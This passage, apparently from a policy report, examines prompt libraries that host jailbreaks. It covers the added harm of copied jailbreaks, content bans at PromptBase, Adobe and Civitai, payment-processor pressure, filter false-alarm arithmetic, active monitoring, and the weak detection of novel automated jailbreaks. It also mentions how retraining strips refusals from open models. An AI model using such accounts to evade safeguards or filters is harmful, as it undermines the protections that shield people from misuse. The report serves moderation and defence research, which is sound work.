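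People with some technical skill don't need a jailbreak for these models, because retraining can remove the safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues added refusals to two Llama models and then removed them by retraining, which largely preserved accuracy. Other people can then download a model that someone has already retrained. Souly and colleagues used one called Dolphin, which often gave high-quality answers to forbidden questions.

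### What a copied jailbreak adds

The harm a jailbreak adds depends on what its user could have done without it. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A jailbreak with a perfect score on their test would therefore save its user at most about an hour per question. That could matter to someone with hundreds of questions, but they could have found the same information without the jailbreak.

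A search engine is a less suitable comparison for tasks such as writing hundreds of personalised phishing emails, because it can find examples but leaves most of the writing to the user. An unrestricted model can do the writing, but a copied jailbreak may be more convenient because it needs no special hardware and, if it works, does so in a chatbot the user already has.

A jailbreak could do the most damage on a model that can do things other available models can't. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. Companies also put the most effort into defending such models, so an old prompt from a public library is least likely to work on them. Before releasing the earlier GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks.

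Researchers could measure the added harm directly by giving the same tasks to two groups, one with a jailbroken model and the other with a search engine and an unrestricted model. If the first group completed 50% of the tasks and the second 45%, the jailbreak would have raised the completion rate by five percentage points, even if its attack success rate was 90%. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for circulated prompts.

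## Deciding what a library bans and enforcing it

Besides jailbreaks, people submit other prompts that a library may want to refuse, such as those for medical advice, sexual images, pictures of celebrities, imitations of artists, and scams. A model may answer many of these without a jailbreak, so the operator can't rely on the model's safeguards to block them.

### Rules in use

PromptBase refuses prompts that could cause harm, such as prompts for chatbots that give medical advice or prompts that promote illegal activity. It explains that many of its users are beginners who may not know how far to trust a model. Sellers can't make these prompts, or prompts that break the model maker's rules, acceptable by editing them.

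PromptBase bans medical chatbots completely, so its staff don't have to judge whether the advice is correct. OpenAI's GPT Store allowed them, and in *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) found 6,233 there. They asked 1,500 of these GPTs a clinical question, five times each, and used software to score the answers. Between 25% and 30% of the GPTs scored below 0.8 for factual accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no relationship with the number of conversations or with reviews, so a store can't rely on its users to find the inaccurate ones.

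Ogundoyin and colleagues also report that 49.8% of the sample broke OpenAI's policies, but the evidence for that figure is much weaker. They used software to give each GPT a risk score, and set the cut-off between compliant and non-compliant with a clustering program, which groups similar items. Such a program will find a higher-risk group in almost any collection, whether or not its members have broken a rule.

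Shen, Shen and colleagues got a very different result for the whole store in *GPTRACKER*. They collected 755,297 custom GPTs between March and October 2024 and identified 2,051, or about 0.3%, whose names, descriptions or suggested questions showed that they broke OpenAI's rules. The true number must be higher, because the researchers couldn't see the builders' instructions. They also left out legal, financial and health advice, on which they found OpenAI's rules increasingly unclear.

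They classed 544 of the 2,051 as fraud. Words typical of this group related to getting AI-written text past detectors, and one builder published 97 GPTs for that purpose in four hours. A student could use such a GPT to cheat, but someone else might only want a less stilted letter, so a library that bans fraud has to specify which uses the ban covers.

PromptBase bans any prompt that may produce nudity or other adult material because companies that process card payments, such as Stripe, have strict policies against it. PromptBase concedes that "prompts are just text" but prefers not to test how these companies would view them.

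Adobe's stock image library has the clearest rule on artists' names. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars all three from the prompts, titles and keywords of submitted AI images. It also bars phrases such as "in the style of". The rule makes no exception for dead artists, so nobody has to check when an artist died, but it excludes styles that have been free to copy for centuries. A prompt library could enforce the rule more easily than Adobe can because it has the prompt's text and can search it for names, although the search would miss a template that leaves a blank marked [ARTIST] for the user to fill in.

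| Type of prompt | A rule in use | A case the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | PromptBase refuses it | A company wants to test its own chatbot |
| Dangerous advice | PromptBase refuses medical chatbots | The prompt puts a doctor's letter into plain words |
| Sexual content | PromptBase refuses anything that may produce it | The prompt is for life drawing or sex education |
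| Real people | Adobe bars their names | The picture is political satire |
| Artists' names | Adobe bars them, living or dead | The style is three hundred years old |
| Fraud | OpenAI prohibits it | The prompt makes AI-written text sound human |

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Users can also post paid requests, called bounties, for others to fulfil. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 48% were for adult content, a category that includes graphic violence, and the share rose over time.

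The bounties included 323 requests for deepfakes, which are AI-generated images of real people. Women were the subject of 289 and men of 31. Only 24 of the 323 were openly for adult material, but that probably understates the problem. Most bounties of all kinds were for a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model a new subject or style. Someone who gets a LoRA of an actress's face can later use it to make pictures not described in the request.

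Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but the requests continued. Its notice for bounty pages involving real people limited images to "work-safe" ones and included instructions for the person depicted to request removal. The notice was missing from about 14% of the ordinary deepfake requests and from ten of the 24 adult ones. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake bounties, so staff could have found many of them by watching a few accounts.

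Payment companies had a much faster effect. In spring 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and made images of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card payments still stopped on 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. That same week, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing both new laws and the processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. According to an unofficial copy of Civitai's notice, *Policy Update* (2025), the ban covered even innocent pictures and was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies.

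By October, Civitai was accepting card payments again on a separate site without adult content, according to an unofficial copy of a later Civitai notice (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a competitor, Tensor.Art, restricted sexual and celebrity models under similar pressure and called the restrictions temporary.

Ghosh and colleagues found that bounty payments were small, averaging $6.00 for adult bounties and $5.30 for the rest, with a total of about $27,300, though some users also paid each other privately. But a payment processor that objects to one category cuts off the whole site, so an operator can lose its card income over content that earns it very little. This explains why PromptBase is so cautious. Its option of paying sellers in digital tokens doesn't remove the risk as long as buyers still pay by card.

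Payment processors can force a site to act against serious abuse, but they also decide what lawful material people can easily sell. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticises similar pressure on the game store Itch.io as a threat to art and communication. A free library doesn't need card payments, but it still depends on its hosting company.

### Enforcement on GitHub, Reddit, FlowGPT and the GPT Store

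GitHub's rules depend largely on purpose. It allows material for security research even if attackers could also use it, but prohibits using the site to support ongoing attacks. It also bans projects for making intimate images of people without their consent. Someone can therefore present a collection of jailbreaks as research and keep it online, regardless of why people download it.

Reddit closed its main jailbreak forum in December 2025. That took far less work than judging each post, but it also removed the harmless discussion. By contrast, FlowGPT left most of the reported malicious projects online in the one case that researchers followed up.

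OpenAI responded faster to a much longer list. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 custom GPTs to the company on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone two weeks later. This was by far the largest removal in their data, which suggests that OpenAI's own checks had missed most of these GPTs even though their public descriptions revealed the violations. Five builders made replacements after a removal. One had named a GPT "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" and left "[JAILBROKEN]" out of the replacement's name.

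### How many of a filter's flags are right

A large library needs software to choose which prompts its staff should read. Suppose a filter catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 2% of other prompts. If p is the share of jailbreaks among all prompts, the share of flags that are right is:

0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

As with the skill scanners, the result depends heavily on how common the harmful items are. Here is what the filter would do with 10,000 prompts:

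| Share of jailbreaks | Jailbreaks caught | Other prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, as on AIPRM in 2023 | 57 of 60 | 199 | 22% |
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 198 | 32% |
| 4.6%, as on FlowGPT in 2023 | 437 of 460 | 191 | 70% |

At 1%, a library that deleted every flagged prompt automatically would lose about two harmless prompts for each jailbreak it removed. Staff could instead read the 293 flagged prompts in about five hours, at a minute each.

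Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few jailbreaks. If 1% of prompts are jailbreaks, catching every one would raise the share of correct flags only from 32% to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

The search for misused custom GPTs used a language model to score each GPT's public description against OpenAI's rules, and the model flagged 3,166. Two researchers then read them all and kept the 2,051 (about 65%) that both considered misused. They agreed in about 86% of cases, so the result for roughly one flagged GPT in seven depended on who was reading.

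Shen and colleagues give an example of why bans are hard for software to enforce. A GPT that detects fake news and one that writes it are described in nearly the same words, so a program that compares texts by overall meaning may treat them alike.

### Role-play and ageing filters

Harmless role-play causes many false alarms because it resembles a common type of jailbreak. Someone who writes a prompt for a murder-mystery evening gives the model a name, a criminal past and some secrets, and tells it never to step out of character. A jailbreak prompt may do all of this too, but its character exists to cancel the model's safeguards, usually for whatever request the user adds. A filter trained on typical phrases may fail to distinguish the two.

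A library that uses the detector Piet and colleagues built should expect more false alarms than the very few it raised in testing. The ordinary requests in the test came from people's conversations with a chatbot. The researchers deliberately left out harmless prompts from prompt-sharing sites and forums because so many were role-play or descriptions of imaginary worlds, but those are the prompts a library has to screen.

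A filter also misses more jailbreaks as prompts change, unless its operator retrains it. Retraining the filter on its own classifications worked as well as paying people to label every new prompt, provided it started with a month of human-labelled examples.

A filter that started with only a week of labelled examples and was retrained monthly without human labels caught 95.6% of jailbreaks. It would have caught 95.5% with no retraining, and 99.8% if people had labelled the new examples. A small library with few examples therefore can't rely on retraining without human labels to keep its filter current.

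Retraining also did little against completely new attack methods. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically, neither of which had contributed to the training data. It caught only 10% of the successful attacks from one and 14% from the other.

Their alternative, which they call active monitoring, tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful reply, a program replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the new replies cover at least five kinds, the program classes the prompt as a jailbreak. This caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks.

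Active monitoring can also separate role-play from jailbreaks. A long story written to get one explicit scene tends to produce that scene again, whatever request the program inserts, so all ten replies show the same kind of harm. But the method missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the retrained detector did, and each suspicious prompt needs at least ten extra runs. A library would also have to choose the test model carefully, because a commercial service could suspend the library's account for sending forbidden requests, and a weakly protected open model may answer prompts that a leading model would refuse.

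### Should a library host jailbreaks openly?

The usual argument for hosting jailbreaks is that AI developers learn about flaws from them. There is good evidence that developers use public examples. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted most of the circulated prompts that had worked on earlier versions, and OpenAI tests newer models against known jailbreaks. Some Discord users asked one another to keep a prompt off public sites, evidently because they believed publicity led to fixes. But a private report would tell the developer just as much. Publication is more useful when the finder won't report the flaw privately or the company won't act on the report.

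Researchers also need examples to study. Piet and colleagues could reconstruct how jailbreaks changed during 2023 because the Internet Archive had saved many copies of JailbreakChat. No comparable record of a public library seems to exist for later years. This is a good reason for somebody to keep a collection, but not necessarily to let everyone read it.

Defenders of open hosting add that a ban only moves the sharing elsewhere, often to closed groups. When Reddit closed its forum, some members moved to Discord. After Civitai's ban, however, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a site open to anyone, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported.

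Even so, the move was far from complete. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, had counted nearly 35,000 deepfake models on one popular site, which Ghosh and colleagues identify as Civitai. If the two counts cover the same sort of model, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. The five builders who remade their custom GPTs are also few compared with the 1,316 GPTs that OpenAI removed. Others may have returned under new accounts, though, and the data end about a month after the main removal. Overall, bans seem to reduce what people can easily find.

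Opponents argue that a library supplies jailbreaks to people who couldn't write their own. The user study of copied jailbreaks and the paid trade both show that people rely on ready-made ones. It is less clear how much harm follows, because old prompts probably work poorly on leading models and a search engine can often supply the same information.

The other objection is that people who saved a jailbreak prompt still have it after a company blocks it. Nobody can recall those copies, but they are of little use unless someone revises them. On models that people download, however, an old jailbreak may work indefinitely.

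The case for removal is therefore strongest for a new jailbreak that works on a leading model, because a public copy can do the most damage in the weeks before the fix. A blocked prompt from 2023 does much less harm if it stays online, and it may be useful to researchers. A general library still has little reason to host either, because most of its visitors came for something else and it could lose its payment processor or web host over a collection of jailbreaks.

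### Reporting first, waiting and restricting access

A library that receives a new jailbreak can report it to the model's developer before deciding whether to publish. Developers have an interest in encouraging such reports. In 2025, OpenAI gave finders a reason to report privately by offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological misuse.

Libraries vary widely in how they respond to reports. LangChain fixed the flaw in its prompt hub eight days after Noma Security reported it, while FlowGPT took no action on most of the projects reported to it. A report therefore needs a deadline. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days before they publish, so that the maker can't ignore the report.

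Deadlines suit jailbreaks less well, because one prompt may work on several companies' models, and each company needs a report and time to respond. If the prompt also works on models that people have downloaded, waiting won't fix those copies. The library then has to decide whether publishing the prompt would ever be justified.

A library could publish a short entry for each jailbreak, with the date, the general type and the models affected, and give the full text only to developers and approved researchers. This would preserve most of the research value. But somebody has to check the applicants, an approved person can still leak the text, and strict requirements would exclude capable amateurs, such as the student who created JailbreakChat.

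Piet and colleagues released their whole dataset publicly, arguing that people already knew the jailbreaks in it and that better defences were worth the remaining risk. That argument is reasonable for prompts from 2023 but would be poor for a new jailbreak.

### Who is legally answerable

Legal responsibility may fall on the prompt's author, the library, or the person who uses the prompt, depending on the country and on what each did.

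The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024. A library with users in the EU must give people an easy way to report illegal content, handle reports carefully, and explain any removal to the uploader. The library generally isn't liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post, and a sufficiently clear report can count as knowledge. The Act doesn't require the library to search all its prompts for illegal ones. Small companies are exempt from some further duties, such as running an internal appeals system, but they still have to accept reports.

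These duties cover only illegal content, not everything that breaks a company's rules. A jailbreak that only violates OpenAI's terms usually isn't illegal in itself, so a report about it wouldn't oblige the library to remove it. A prompt written to help with a specific fraud might be illegal.

American libraries have broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents most lawsuits that treat a website as the publisher of something a user wrote, so a fraud victim would find it hard to sue a library for displaying the prompt behind the fraud. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or text the library wrote itself. A site that also runs the prompt and shows the model's reply has a weaker claim to protection, because it helped to produce the reply. Courts have said little about whether AI output counts as someone else's content.

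The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, of identifiable people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act could apply to the sample pictures beside a prompt, but it doesn't ban the prompt's text.

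Britain has gone further towards making the tools themselves illegal. In February 2025, the government proposed prison terms of up to five years for people who possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, and up to three years for possessing manuals on using AI for such abuse. A set of prompts could plausibly count as a manual. The proposals were part of the Crime and Policing Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of 2025, so an operator with British users should check which provisions are in force. Staff should never run a suspected prompt of this kind to test it, because that could create an illegal image.

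Companies can also sue people who misuse their models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, filed in a case that began in a Virginia federal court in 2024, accuses four named people of using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to make sexual images, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and says its members got in with stolen customer credentials and resold the access. The complaint doesn't establish that publishing a jailbreak is unlawful, because it contains only one side's accusations and concerns a group accused of breaking into accounts rather than a library that only displays text.
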